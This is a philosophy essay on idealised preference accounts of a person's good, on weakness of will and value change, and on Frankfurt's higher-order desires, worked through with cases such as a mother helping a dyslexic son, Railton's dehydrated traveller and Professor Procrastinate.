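# Akrasia, value change and the authority of idealised preferences

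## Preferences, endorsed values and idealised preferences

Idealised preference accounts, also called idealising subjectivism, say that what is good for a person, or what she has reason to do, depends on what she would want if she were better informed and thinking well. In *Subjectivism and Idealization*, David Sobel (2009) credits John Stuart Mill with helping to inspire the view, and counts Henry Sidgwick, Richard Brandt, John Rawls and Peter Railton among the philosophers who developed or endorsed it. People often fail to act on the values they stand by, and those values change, so it is unclear which of a person's attitudes any such theory should start from, and why the improved attitudes should bind anyone.

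Nora, a hypothetical mother, wants to be patient with her ten-year-old son but is not. Every evening he spends most of an hour on one page of reading homework. After about forty minutes she raises her voice, takes the book from him and reads the page aloud herself so they can both stop.

That is what Nora does, but what she wants is more mixed. She wants the evening to be over and she wants the boy to learn to read. Both are first-order preferences, meaning preferences about actions or outcomes, and at minute forty the wish for the evening to be over is stronger. She also wishes she did not feel the urge to shout. This is a second-order desire, meaning a desire about one's own desires. More specifically, she wants her desire to help the boy to be the one that moves her to act when it competes with the urge. The American philosopher Harry Frankfurt introduced the term "second-order volition"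 for wanting a particular first-order desire to be the one that moves one to act.

If someone asks Nora on a quiet Sunday what matters in bringing up a child, she will say patience, and mean it. Patience is one of her reflectively endorsed values, which are the values a person actually stands by when she thinks about what to care about.

Now suppose that the boy is dyslexic, not dawdling, and nobody has noticed. Waiting calmly at the kitchen table will not help him much. He needs an assessment and a different kind of teaching, and the months of waiting set him back. If Nora knew all this, she would want herself to stop waiting and ring the school. That is her idealised preference. A person's idealised preferences are what they would want under specified better conditions, such as full information and sound reasoning.

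Endorsed and idealised preferences are easy to confuse because people use the phrase "what she really wants" for both. Nora's endorsement of patience is an attitude she actually has on Sunday, and she may have it out of ignorance or because her own mother shouted. Her idealised preference is what she would want under conditions that do not actually hold, and she may never have had a thought resembling it. The two can therefore conflict, as they do here, where Nora endorses a patience that amounts to waiting and a better-informed Nora would want her to stop waiting.

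The conflict in this version of the case can fairly be called shallow, because Nora values patience only as a way to help the boy, and the diagnosis corrects her view of the means. Suppose instead that she values never raising her voice for its own sake, but would stop valuing it if she saw clearly how much of the ideal was fear of resembling her mother. Information would then change one of her ends. Some philosophers give no authority to changes of this kind. Donald Hubin, whose view Sobel discusses, gives authority only to the intrinsic desires a person actually has, and uses facts to find out what would satisfy them. Most idealisers make the more ambitious claim that facts may reshape the ends as well.

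These things also have to be found out in different ways. A psychologist could film what Nora does. To learn her attitudes, he could use an explicit measure, which asks people to report their attitudes, or an implicit measure, which instead infers them from performance on a test, usually from reaction times. Neither measure can detect an idealised preference, because the idealised Nora who would have it does not exist, so someone has to argue for it from the facts about the actual Nora.

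### The generic account

Most versions of the view fit one formula:

> X is good for A if and only if A+, a version of A with specified improvements, would want X for A in A's circumstances.

The closing phrase is there because Nora and Nora+ need different things. Nora+ already knows the diagnosis, so she has no use for an assessment, but she can still want one for Nora, who does not know it.

Much of the disagreement is about the "specified improvements". Peter Railton, who introduced the label A+ in *Moral Realism* (1986), gives A+ complete knowledge of herself and her surroundings and faultless reasoning about means. Brandt asked which desires would survive what he called cognitive psychotherapy, which Loeb, in *Full-Information Theories of Individual Good* (1995), explains as the fullest possible criticism of desires by facts and logic. Murphy (1999) points out that Brandt supplies only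 established facts, whereas Sidgwick and Railton supply all the facts. Bernard Williams, on Sobel's reading, required only that the person have no false beliefs. David Lewis, in *Dispositional theories of value* (1989), defined a value as whatever we would be disposed to value under ideal conditions, and listed five questions this definition raises, including which conditions are ideal. The choice matters because Nora may only be puzzled if she loses her false belief that her son is dawdling, whereas with the full facts she would know whom to ring.

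The formula also needs a "because". As it stands, someone could accept it while thinking that goodness has nothing to do with desire and that A+ is merely very good at detecting goodness. Sobel's subjectivist makes the stronger claim that the right sort of desire grounds the truth about what is good for a person, rather than just tracking it. On this view, X is good for Nora because Nora+ would want it for her.

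It also needs a restriction because, as Rosati (1995) observes, not everything a fully informed person might want herself to want is part of her own good. Nora+ might want Nora to give up a job she loves and teach the boy at home, even though this would leave Nora significantly worse off. Theories of a person's good therefore count only some of what A+ wants, though it has proved hard to say which part. Theories of reasons for action have usually not included this restriction, since people have reasons to do things that do not benefit them.

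The account is attractive because it allows people to be wrong about what is good for them without positing values independent of anyone's attitudes. Sobel describes a woman who is desperate to marry her high-school sweetheart but doesn't know that the marriage would make her unhappy, and a man who has no desire for pineapple but would love it if he tried it. If actual desires settled what is good for people, the marriage would be good for her and the pineapple would not benefit him. A believer in independent values can avoid both results, but then has to say what these values are and why they should matter to someone who doesn't care about them. The idealiser can avoid the same results just by pointing out that both people are ignorant of something.

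In a 2005 paper that Sobel's article answers, David Enoch doubted that this position is stable. He argued that it makes sense to put a fresh battery in a watch because there is a correct time for the watch to match. If the watch's reading determined the time, no reading could be wrong and there would be nothing to repair. Enoch likewise asked why, if desires make things good, anyone should improve them. Sobel replies that a desire formed in ignorance is a desire for the option as the person falsely imagines it. Information lets the person see what the option would really be like, which is a fact about the option and not a value judgement. Similarly, someone running a careful ice cream tasting has people clear their palates between flavours, but need not have any opinion about which flavour should win.

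This seems right as far as information goes. The woman who longs for her sweetheart longs for a marriage that is not available. But the defence covers less than many idealisers want. If they also make A+ calmer or more self-controlled than A, it is not clear that calm gives anyone a better forecast of what an option would be like, and Sobel himself says that this rationale fails for an idealisation that cannot be relied on to give an accurate forecast. The gap matters for people like Nora, whose trouble on most evenings is that she shouts despite knowing she should not.

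### Acting against one's own judgement

Akrasia is intentionally acting against one's own judgement of what is best. Nora is akratic if, as she reaches for the book, she thinks it would be better to leave it where it is.

Socrates denied that this ever happens. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Weakness of Will* (2008), he claims in Plato's *Protagoras* that nobody who knows or even believes that a better course is open to him will continue with the worse one. R. M. Hare reached much the same conclusion in 1952. He held that sincerely judging that one ought to do something involves telling oneself to do it, and that a person who can obey but doesn't never fully accepted the judgement. If Socrates and Hare are right, people never freely act against what they judge best. Nora must then have thought shouting best when she shouted, and her Sunday remarks about patience were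 either lip service or an opinion she had since dropped.

Donald Davidson, writing in 1970, was certain that akrasia occurs and asked how it could, given two principles that are hard to give up. The first is that if someone judges one action better than another, she wants to do it more. The second is that if she wants to do it more and believes she is free to do either, she will do it if she intentionally does either. Together these seem to imply that Nora's case is impossible. Davidson replied by distinguishing the judgement that all the considerations, taken together, favour leaving the book from the judgement that leaving the book is better. His akratic person makes only the first, like a detective who sees that the evidence points to the colonel but has not yet concluded that the colonel did it. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, most later writers think this account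 covers too few cases. Michael Bratman's character Sam, drinking heavily the night before an early start, says that it would be best to abstain and goes on drinking. Sam's case seems possible, and if it is, nobody can infer a person's values simply from what she does.

Richard Holton has argued that philosophers are wrong to equate weakness of will with acting against one's judgement. He distinguishes this from abandoning a resolution, which is an intention formed to withstand inclinations that a person expects to feel later. According to the Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews review of his book *Willing, Wanting, Waiting*, weakness of will is the unreasonable revision of a resolution in response to those inclinations. A runner who resolved to run even when listless is weak-willed if he stays at home because he feels listless, but not if he stays at home because he has broken a leg. Holton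 at first claimed that this is what ordinary people mean by the phrase. He withdrew the claim that it is all they mean after *What in the world is weakness of will?* (May and Holton, 2010) tested the ordinary concept experimentally, but his distinction does not depend on how people use the phrase.

Nora can fail in two ways. Suppose she resolves at breakfast not to raise her voice. At seven she may shout while still thinking it wrong, which is akrasia. Or she may first persuade herself that the boy needs a firm hand tonight. She is then not akratic, because her action agrees with her judgement at the time, but she has still dropped her resolution under the very pressure it was meant to resist. Holton thinks this is common. In *Reconsidering Resolutions*, Alida Liberman (2016) quotes him as saying that temptation frequently works by "corrupting one's judgement" and not simply by overcoming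 it. Alison McIntyre argues that this is awkward for anyone who treats akrasia as the gravest failure of practical reason, since Nora could avoid akrasia by persuading herself that shouting is right. McIntyre thinks Nora is usually more rational if she shouts while knowing better, and that seems plausible.

A person's judgement of what is best can also be wrong. Suppose Nora still believes a good mother waits, but one evening she loses her temper and rings the school anyway. She has failed by her own standards, yet she has done what Nora+ would want. This is inverse akrasia, in which a person acts well by acting against their own mistaken judgement of what is best.

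### Which attitudes count, and for whom

Akrasia makes it unclear which of a person's present attitudes an idealised preference account should count. Forty minutes into the homework hour, Nora has an urge to shout, a wish to be rid of the urge and a belief that shouting is wrong. Information alone may not settle which of these should count, since Nora+ knows all about dyslexia and might still find the hour unbearable. An idealiser can make Nora+ self-controlled, but this sides with Nora's endorsed values against her temper before the idealisation begins, and it needs a defence other than Sobel's. If the idealiser instead leaves the temper in and lets Nora+ weigh it with everything else, Nora's endorsed values have no special standing.

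Value change, which is change over time in what a person cares about for its own sake, raises the problem of which time's attitudes count. Suppose that by fifty-five Nora has come to care about frankness more than calm, and finds her younger self rather mealy-mouthed. This differs from learning of the diagnosis, if she then went on caring about the same things and only altered her plans. It also differs from present bias, in which a person gives extra weight to whatever is immediate and so reverses an earlier plan when the moment comes. At breakfast a present-biased Nora prefers the calm hour, at seven she prefers instant quiet, and by morning she prefers the calm hour again. When her values change, she need not have been missing any fact at either age, so an A+ built from the younger woman and one built from the older may give different advice. Railton says in a note that, strictly, his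 formula defines what is good for A at a particular time, and he leaves the evolution of interests aside. Adding the date keeps the two pieces of advice from contradicting each other, but it does not settle which Nora should follow in a choice that will shape her life at both ages.

The problems arise together on the evening when Nora talks herself into using a firm hand. Whether her judgement was corrupted or she honestly changed her mind depends partly on whether we should believe what she thought at breakfast or what she thought at seven that evening.

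Both problems concern the authority of a set of attitudes to settle what a person should do, or what others should do for her. The case for giving idealised preferences some authority over Nora's own choices is fairly good. People who doubt whether they want the right thing often suspect that they know too little, and Railton notes that learning what they would want with full information directly addresses that suspicion. Zhuang (2025), in *An Objection to Railton's Full-Information Analysis of Non-Moral Value*, is less convinced. Zhuang imagines David, who is miserable in a foreign city and has a music festival near his flat. An idealised David might love music and want David to go, but the actual David may have no feeling for music, and Zhuang thinks it odd to call the festival good for him. Taking the closing phrase of the formula seriously removes some of the oddness. If David as he is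 would be bored all evening, A+ knows that and has no evident reason to want him to go. If he would enjoy it once there, his case is like the pineapple case, and most people do not resent being told to try something.

Whether others may act on a person's idealised preferences is a further question. Suppose that Nora's sister, a teacher, recognises the signs of dyslexia and correctly works out what Nora+ would want. It does not follow that she may have the boy assessed behind Nora's back. She could easily have been mistaken, since, as Sobel acknowledges, critics often complain that nobody could know much about what a highly idealised person would want. Even if she could not be mistaken, she would need some right to act, and Nora's actual refusal might count against that right, however ill-informed it was. Adding that Nora+ would consent does not help much, because that consent is another idealised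 preference, and the dispute is about whether idealised preferences entitle anyone to overrule the actual Nora.

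## The dehydrated traveller and his idealised adviser

Lonnie, a character Railton invented to illustrate his account, feels miserable while travelling in a foreign country. He craves a tall glass of milk because he wants something familiar that will settle his stomach. He doesn't know that he is dehydrated, which travellers often don't notice from how they feel. Milk is hard to digest and would make him worse. He would soon feel better if he drank plenty of clear fluid, which would also help with his homesickness.

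To get from these facts to advice, Railton imagines Lonnie with the knowledge and reasoning of an A+ and unlimited powers of imagination. This improved man, Lonnie-Plus, can see what milk and water would each do, and how distasteful Lonnie would find the water. Railton asks what Lonnie-Plus would want himself to want if he were in Lonnie's place, with Lonnie's stomach and ignorance, rather than what Lonnie-Plus would like to drink. Lonnie-Plus would presumably want to want clear fluids, or at least to act in a way that would satisfy such a want. So clear fluids are good for Lonnie and milk is not.

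Railton holds that the facts Lonnie-Plus relies on, rather than his wish, make the fluids good. These facts include Lonnie's constitution and tastes, the drinks available and the effects of further dehydration. Railton compares Lonnie-Plus to a physicist who knows everything relevant about a sample of uranium and puts the probability of a certain rate of decay at one fifth. The physicist gives that figure because of how uranium behaves, and uranium would behave the same way if he had never thought about it. Sobel's subjectivist holds a slightly different view, that the desire itself makes the thing good.

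Railton also thinks that a person's interests help to explain what happens to him. Tad, another dehydrated traveller, happens to want clear fluids, drinks them and perks up, while Lonnie stays listless. Lonnie may also end up drinking clear fluids, by luck. After the milk has made him feel worse, he notices a sign for 7-Up, buys a bottle because the brand is familiar, buys several more, and wakes up the next day much better. If this keeps happening on later trips, he will come to want clear drinks when he is ill, perhaps without knowing why.

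The 7-Up case offers some evidence about idealised preferences that doesn't depend on anyone imagining Lonnie-Plus. If people's wants move towards their interests through trial and error, the wants of experienced people are a rough guide to what an idealised self would advise. This guide is most reliable where the body responds within hours. Railton extends the idea to careers with the example of an undergraduate who takes courses in mathematics and philosophy and discovers that philosophy suits him better. He admits that the mechanism becomes less reliable as the link between an interest and any felt satisfaction becomes less direct. He also thinks people quite often live out a normal life without recognising some of their most fundamental interests.

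Lonnie's case is also easy because he wanted to feel better all along, and Lonnie-Plus corrects him only about the means. Zhuang challenges Railton on things that are good for their own sake, as music might be for David, the man with the festival near his flat. If we must already know that music is good for David to tell what the idealised David would want, Zhuang thinks the account becomes circular. If we infer those wants from David's present love of music, his good depends on his present state of mind, which Railton hoped to avoid. If we infer them from the music lover David would become, David can ask what that person has to do with him. The charge of circularity seems weak, since there can be a fact about what David would come to love even if nobody can predict it. David's question is harder, and it returns below in Connie Rosati's objection.

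### What the ideal self needs

Richard Brandt, Railton and Michael Smith all improve the person before consulting her desires, but they improve different things about her. In Brandt's cognitive psychotherapy, she brings the relevant available information to mind repeatedly, vividly and at the right moments, including when the desire is active, without anyone telling her what to value. A desire is rational if it would survive this treatment. Lonnie, for example, would picture the cramps whenever he pictured the milk, and the thought of milk might eventually put him off. A desire that no amount of exposure could shift would count as rational, even if the person wished it gone.

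Railton gives Lonnie more information but does not require his desire for milk to fade. If Lonnie learned what milk would do to him, Railton says, he would no longer want that desire to be effective. In Frankfurt's terms, Lonnie would form a second-order volition against his craving, but he might still have the craving. Railton grants more generally that a person may learn that his idealised self would oppose a desire and still have the desire. So his account allows that Lonnie could know all about dehydration and still drink the milk.

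In *The Moral Problem* (1994), Smith says that a fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs, has no false ones, and deliberates correctly. By deliberation he mainly means trying to fit one's desires into a coherent and unified whole. A person adds a general desire if it makes sense of several specific ones, and drops a desire that fits with nothing else she cares about. Smith expects that fully rational people would converge on the same desires this way. He also thinks a person is irrational by her own standards if she doesn't want to do something she believes she would want to do if she were fully rational.

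These differences matter for Nora at minute forty. Her urge to shout might well survive Brandt's treatment, because she has had hundreds of evenings to picture the consequences and still feels it. Railton would give her complete knowledge of herself and her son, but he leaves open what that would do to the urge. Smith could say that the urge fits badly with nearly everything else she wants and that a rational Nora would lack it. This is the most comfortable of the three answers, but it also requires the most assumptions. Sobel's *Practical Reasons and Mistakes of Practical Rationality* (2007) classes Smith's view of reasons as a kind of objectivism. Railton, by contrast, doesn't think that everyone must have the same basic interests, and he accepts that some people might by nature need things the rest of us find repulsive.

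### Why the ideal self must advise

The simpler rule, that a person should do whatever her ideal self would do, fails because the ideal self already knows everything and so has different needs. If Lonnie copied Lonnie-Plus, he would never ask a pharmacist for advice, even when he needed it.

The same problem arises with self-control. Gary Watson described a squash player who has suffered a humiliating defeat and wants to smash his racquet into his opponent's face. In Smith's later version, the player would not be in a rage if he were fully rational, and he would walk across the court and shake hands like a good sport. But the actual player is so angry that he would hit his opponent if he got within reach. It would be foolish to tell him to cross the court because a fully rational version of him would. He should smile from where he is and leave quickly.

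Smith concluded that the ideal self should act as an adviser, not as an example. He imagines the fully rational player considering the actual player's circumstances, including the temper, and forming a desire about what the actual player should do in those circumstances. The generic account also treats the ideal self as an adviser, because its formula concerns what A+ would want "for A in A's circumstances".

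The story needs both a calm adviser and an angry player. If the player had no temper, he could shake his opponent's hand. If the adviser had the same temper as the player, he might use his full information to recommend hitting the opponent on the nose with the racquet. Full information doesn't guarantee that the adviser is calm, though this is easy to overlook because the word "adviser" suggests someone who is.

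It is also unclear how much of a person's bad behaviour should count as part of his circumstances. If the player could not stop himself from hitting his opponent, hardly anyone would say he ought to walk over. But if he could stop himself and simply wouldn't, it is less obvious that he should plan around his temper as if it were outside his control.

### The professor who puts things off

Frank Jackson and Robert Pargetter isolated this question in 1986 with the case of Professor Procrastinate, whom an editor invites to review a book. He is the best person to review it and has the time. The best thing he can do is accept and write the review. But if he accepted, he would keep putting the work off, and the review would come very late or never. That would be worse than declining and letting the editor ask someone else. He is able to write the review, and nothing outside him would stop him.

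Possibilists say he should accept, because accepting is part of the best course open to him and his unwillingness to complete that course is no excuse. Actualists say he should decline, because of what would actually happen if he accepted. Jackson and Pargetter, who were actualists, agreed that he ought to accept and write, taken together, but denied that it follows that he ought to accept.

Suppose that a written review is worth 10, declining is worth 6, and accepting without writing is worth nothing. The possibilist adviser tells the professor to accept as long as he is able to write the review. The actualist adviser's answer depends on what he will do. If the future is settled and the adviser knows that he won't write it, accepting is worth nothing, so he should decline. If the most anyone could know is that there is a 30 per cent chance of his writing it, accepting is worth 3, which is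 less than 6. The actualist would tell him to accept only if he were more than 60 per cent likely to write it.

An idealised preference account has trouble with both answers. An adviser who recommends the best option open to the professor will recommend accepting, even though he wants things to go well and knows exactly what will happen when the professor accepts. His recommendation looks more like a description of what a professor without the vice would do than a wish on behalf of the actual professor. Turning the ideal self into an adviser was supposed to correct that mistake. Such an adviser would also send the squash player across the court, provided the player was merely unwilling to control himself.

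If the adviser recommends only what the professor will carry through, the professor's vice reduces what he has reason to do. A colleague with the same abilities and the same free afternoon ought to accept, but the professor is excused because he would waste the afternoon. This is less troubling if the account is only about what is good for him, since a man who won't do the work may be better off without it, just as a man who hates swimming is better off without a pool. But if the account is meant to settle what he ought to do, the professor could cite his own unreliability as a reason for declining, even though that unreliability is entirely up to him.

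Jackson and Pargetter's combination of verdicts doesn't remove the difficulty. An adviser who adopted it would want the professor to accept and write, and would also want him to decline, but he can't do both. Jackson and Pargetter can explain why the verdicts are logically consistent, but the professor still needs to know which verdict to act on.

Douglas Portmore has defended a position in between, which depends on what a person can ensure by what he decides now. If the professor could accept, promise a colleague a draft by Friday and thereby make sure that he writes it, the adviser should recommend that, even if the professor is not currently inclined to do it. But if he would abandon every plan he could now make, the adviser should treat the failure as fixed and tell him to decline. This seems the best answer for an account based on advice, since an adviser addresses the person deciding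 now, not the person he will be the night before the deadline. It still excuses the professor if he is bad enough, though not merely because he hasn't tried.

Railton's wording leans towards taking the vice into account, because A+ has to imagine being in A's actual condition. But Railton mainly asks what A+ would want A to want, and the answer would be of little use to this professor. He may already want to write the review and wish that this desire were the one to move him. Since his wants need no correcting, he needs to know instead what to do given that he won't act on them.

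### Whether there could be such an adviser

So far the adviser has only had to know about stomachs, tempers and working habits, but knowing what a whole life would be like is harder. Sobel (1994), in *Full Information Accounts of Well-Being*, argued that identifying a person's good with the preferences she would have if fully informed is unworkable. One of his examples, repeated in his 2009 article, is the first kiss. The lives someone is choosing between might contain different first kisses, and the adviser is supposed to know what each would be like. But once he has experienced some of them, he can no longer experience the others as a person who has never kissed anybody. He might have to forget each life before sampling the next and recover all the memories at the end, and it is not clear that he would then remember what a first kiss was like.

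The example also undermines a suggestion Railton makes in a note. He observes that we often know how a small change in someone's beliefs would alter his desires, and suggests that we might get to A+ by a long series of small changes. He says this works only if the order of the changes makes no difference in the end, which he calls a big "if", and with kisses the order does make a difference.

Rosati's objections go further. According to Norlin's (1995) review of her paper, she argues that some choices are between lives that only different kinds of people could fully appreciate from the inside. Unlike choosing between liquorice and peach ice cream, choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and one of resolute obtuseness involves deciding what kind of person to become, because one must either develop certain sensibilities or let them wither. To appreciate both lives, an adviser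 would have to change so completely between them that he would have no settled character from which to prefer either.

Norlin thinks Rosati shows that this is perplexing but not that it is impossible, which seems fair. He also points out that her arguments threaten only accounts that give the adviser all the information there is. An account that gave a person everything she is capable of knowing might avoid them. But such an adviser could be mistaken about lives outside her range, which are often the lives people most want advice about. Neither problem affects Lonnie's adviser, who can know whether milk or water will stop the cramps without having to experience different lives.

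Rosati also argues that even if the adviser exists, the person he advises may have no reason to care what he wants. Norlin gives the example of someone who freely tells her friends about their failings. Her adviser must feel for her friends to know how much this hurts them, but if she has no empathy, she may not care about his wishes. Norlin compares her to someone who hates chocolate, who need not order a chocolate pie just because an imaginary chocolate-loving self would like her to.

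The pie is not much of a problem, because an adviser who kept her actual tastes in mind would not want her to have it. The friends are more difficult, because the adviser came to care about them by understanding them, and he would be wishing that concern on someone who lacks it. Beaulieu, in *The normative authority of our fully informed judgments*, offers a partial answer. Rosati objects that full-information accounts identify a person with her current motivations, although she may have ideals that conflict with them, and Beaulieu replies that the ideals should be included among the motivations. So if the blunt friend would like to be kinder, the advice appeals to something in her. If she is content as she is, it may not, and an idealiser then has to say that the advice is good for her whether or not she could ever come to care, or else give up the advice.

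There may also be too many advisers. Nora values both frankness and gentleness, and they often conflict. She could become more coherent by giving up some of either. She could also learn the facts in different orders and be moved by different ones. Each route might produce a fully informed Nora who reasons perfectly, and these ideal Noras might disagree about how she should live. Railton allows that A+ could find several lives equally appealing, and says this would only make a person's good plural. But here each adviser is sure of her own recommendation and thinks the others' are mistaken.

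People idealise because actual attitudes are often ignorant or confused, so resemblance to the actual Nora is an odd reason to favour one ideal Nora over another. It is also unclear whether to measure resemblance by the number of values kept or by their strength. A vote among the ideal Noras may not settle the matter either. Suppose that three of them rank three plans. The first prefers moving to the country, then staying put, then going back to university. The second prefers staying, then university, then the country. The third prefers university, then the country, then staying. Two of the three prefer the country to staying, two prefer staying to university, and two prefer university to the country, so a majority would prefer a different plan whichever one is chosen.

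The actual Nora could instead choose which ideal self to trust, as one might choose a trustee. This gives an answer that she can recognise as hers, but it returns much of the authority to the person whose attitudes needed improving. She will probably trust someone patient if she chooses on Sunday, but at minute forty she might prefer an adviser who thinks that raising one's voice does no harm.

### Why idealise at all

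In "Why Idealize?", David Enoch asks why the adviser's wishes should count for more than the person's own, a question that remains even if there is a single, perfectly informed adviser. He presents subjectivists with a dilemma. A view based on actual desires is well motivated but has hopeless implications, such as that milk is good for Lonnie. Idealising the desires improves the implications but removes the motivation. The natural reason to idealise is that the improved desires would track the truth better, but subjectivists cannot give that reason, as Enoch's comparison with the watch was meant to show.

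Sobel reports the other reasons that Enoch considered on the subjectivist's behalf. One is that idealised desires might fit our judgements about what is good for people, but Enoch thinks that many theories could be made to fit, and that a theory needs more in its favour. Another comes from David Lewis, who pointed out that people who are unsure what to value try to imagine the options more fully. Enoch replies that they do so because they believe, perhaps wrongly, that there are independent values which careful imagining helps them to detect. The last is that subjectivists may be deliberately revising ordinary thought, and Enoch concedes that his arguments don't refute a theory offered on those terms. This is a large concession because, as Sobel notes, Brandt, Lewis and Railton all offered their theories as revisions of this kind.

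A better reply for Railton might be that Lonnie was dehydrated before Lonnie-Plus considered the matter, so Lonnie-Plus had something to track. But the facts about dehydration concern only fluids and stomachs, and on their own they do not favour any drink. If they give Lonnie an interest only because Lonnie-Plus would respond to them with a certain want, Enoch can ask why that response should matter more than Lonnie's actual craving.

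Sobel's own reply, in 2009, rests on the accurate forecast that information provides. He adds that idealisers can hardly have rigged the procedure to get the answers they wanted, because it is so hard to know what a fully informed person would want. He also denies that actual desires are the natural starting point. Enoch thought they were, because subjectivists don't want a person's good to be alien to her. Sobel answers that people are rarely alienated from what they would want if they knew more. Visitors to a town ask the locals where to eat, and nobody objects that the resulting desire would be alien to him. But people are often alienated from desires they actually have, as Nora is from her urge to shout.

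These arguments support giving the adviser information but not removing his weakness, and Sobel had separated the two in 2007. He wrote that subjectivists usually illustrate mistakes with people who lack facts, such as Hume's fruit lover, who doesn't know that the fruit is rotten, or Bernard Williams's man who is about to drink petrol because he believes it is gin. But a person can apparently have all the facts and still go wrong in what she does with them, and Sobel names weakness of will as the most obvious case. Railton does exclude lapses of instrumental rationality, but Sobel reads this condition as applying only once the person's ends are fixed, so it doesn't determine which ends she should have formed. A subjectivist also can't call her deliberation faulty merely because it led her to a strange conclusion, such as resolving to spend her life counting blades of grass.

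Some weakness of will involves a bad forecast. An angry squash player probably pictures the blow but not the disciplinary hearing. Sobel's argument then justifies calming the adviser down, since a calm man would see both. But suppose the adviser fully pictures the hearing, the ban and his own shame, and is still so angry that he thinks the blow would be worth it. Since his forecast is already perfect, the idealiser needs some other reason to remove the anger.

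He could say that weakness is irrational, and that the authoritative desires are those a person would have if she were more rational. Sobel mentions an argument of this kind in his 2009 article, but only to support giving her true information, and he sets it aside because it isn't what most subjectivists seem to have had in mind. Extended to weakness, the argument has some force when she acts against her own judgement, because she then fails by a standard she accepts. It has less force against the angry adviser, who has judged that the blow is worth it and so would not be acting against his judgement. When judgement and urge do conflict, the argument favours the judgement without showing that it is the better of the two.

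## The unwilling addict

Harry Frankfurt had a different reason for setting some urges aside, which is that the person has already disowned them. His example, from the 1971 essay *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person*, is a man who hates his drug addiction. He wants both to take the drug and to refrain. He has tried everything he can think of to overcome the craving and has failed every time. But he has a second-order volition in favour of refraining, so he is not neutral between the two desires.

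Some second-order desires are not volitions. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats addicts and wants to feel the craving himself to understand them better. The doctor doesn't want to take the drug, and before the craving starts he might make sure he can't get any. He wants to have the desire without wanting to act on it, whereas the unwilling addict cares which of his desires he acts on.

Frankfurt contrasts the unwilling addict with two men who have the same physical dependence. The wanton addict may also feel torn, and he may reason carefully about where to buy the drug, but he doesn't care which of his desires prevails. Frankfurt also counts very young children and all non-human animals as wantons. The willing addict is delighted with his craving and would try to revive it if it faded. Frankfurt denies that this man's will is free, since he would take the drug even if he wished he wouldn't,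 but still thinks he takes it freely and is responsible for doing so. The philosopher Thomas Scanlon explains that the willing addict acts on a desire he wants to act on only by coincidence.

Frankfurt argues that the unwilling addict can meaningfully claim that the force moving him to take the drug is not his own. Frankfurt grants that the desire to take the drug and the desire to refrain are both literally the addict's, but by siding with the second, the addict makes it more truly his own and withdraws from the first. The wanton sides with neither desire, so he can't make the same claim when he takes the drug.

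Frankfurt stipulates that his addict cannot resist, whereas Nora could have left the book on the table. But if he is right about ownership, his claim would also help an idealiser with Nora. Sobel's argument from accurate forecasts gave no reason to remove her temper when she became Nora+. Frankfurt's view suggests removing it because it was never fully hers.

### Why the higher desire should count

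In *Free Agency*, the source of the squash player example, Watson (1975) doubted that a second-order volition could settle which desire is the addict's own. The addict wants the drug, wants to refrain, and wants the desire to refrain to win. That last want is itself a desire, so Frankfurt seems only to have added another competing desire. It isn't the strongest, since the addict always gives in to the craving. Frankfurt needs it to count for more because it is about the other desires, but it isn't obvious why that should matter. He even allows that someone might form second-order volitions capriciously, without thinking seriously about what is at stake.

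If the volition has authority because the addict also wants to have it, the same question arises about this third-order desire. Either the series of desires never ends, which no human mind could manage, or it stops at a desire that no higher one supports. If authority always comes from a higher-order desire, the topmost desire has none and cannot give any to the desires below it. If the topmost desire can have authority without such support, it is unclear why the desire to refrain, or even the craving, could not have it in the same way.

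Sometimes the second-order desire also seems to be the wrong one to treat as authoritative. Knobe (2024), in *Second-Order Desires Are Not What Matters*, describes Sandra, who desperately wants another hit of heroin but wishes she could stop craving it and live a very different life. Many people feel that the craving is not part of her true self. Knobe contrasts this with a reversed case. Suppose, for instance, that Sandra wants to stay clean but wishes she craved heroin, because everyone she knows uses it. Her second-order desire now favours the drug, but it would be strange to conclude that her true self longs to be an addict. If so, the original wish seemed authoritative because of what Sandra wished for, not because it was a wish about a desire.

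Frankfurt anticipated the regress. He wrote that only common sense and "a saving fatigue" stop a person from forming desires of ever higher orders. But he thought the series could also end non-arbitrarily if the person identifies decisively with one of his first-order desires. Such a commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders and leaves no further question to ask. Watson thought this reply was either lame or an admission that identification depends on commitment rather than on the order of the desire. Norris (2010), in *Frankfurt on Second-Order Desires and the Concept of a Person*, agrees that it looks like a stopgap, and complains that Frankfurt never explains what makes the higher-level endorsement rightfully binding.

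In a 1987 essay Frankfurt compared the decisive person to someone checking a sum. At some point she stops, though she could check again, because she is confident that she would keep getting the same answer. The comparison helps show that stopping needn't be arbitrary, but a sum has a correct answer whether or not anyone checks it. If the addict is confident only that he would go on wanting the same thing, he may just be stubborn. If he is confident that further thought would show he was right, his commitment gets its authority from what he would then conclude, which is already close to an idealised preference.

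Frankfurt later gave more weight to wholeheartedness. According to *Desires and Beliefs* (2014), he requires that the person be satisfied with her higher-order desire, meaning that she has no aversion to it at a still higher level. This stops the regress because it requires the absence of an objection, not another desire. It also deals sensibly with an addict who wants to quit but half wants to remain the sort of person who doesn't, since he has not made up his mind.

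People can lack objections to a desire for bad reasons. Michael Bratman pointed out that someone might be satisfied in this sense because of depression or exhaustion. An addict who has failed to resist his craving for ten years may stop objecting to it, but it would be cruel to conclude that the craving now has authority over him. The willing addict is also wholehearted, and he shows that a person can fully own a desire and still be making a mistake. Frankfurt could accept this because he was mainly asking which desires are a person's own, but an idealiser also needs to know which of those desires are worth following.

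### Judgements and policies

Watson's alternative begins with the difference between wanting something and thinking it good. He describes a mother who has a sudden urge to drown her screaming child in the bath. She sees no value in drowning him, not even a small value that other considerations outweigh. Watson identifies a person's values with the principles and ends that she would, in a cool and honest moment, describe as making up a good, fulfilling and defensible life. On his view, a person acts unfreely when some other source of motivation prevents her from acting on these values.

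On this view, Frankfurt has the order of explanation backwards. People usually begin by asking what is most worth doing, not by choosing among their desires, and they may settle on something they had never wanted before. Once the addict has concluded that staying clean is best, his reasons for staying clean are also reasons to want his desire to stay clean to be the one he acts on. His second-order volition is real, but it follows from his judgement and adds little to that judgement's authority.

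Watson also argues that the questions stop because a person can reject some of her values only by relying on others, so she can't stand back from all of them at once and still have a point of view from which to judge. This shows that she needs some values, but not that the ones she has are good. In 1987 Watson conceded that a person may do something wholeheartedly without judging it best. A man might think that taking cocaine tonight is a bad idea, yet take it enthusiastically and without feeling moved by an alien force.

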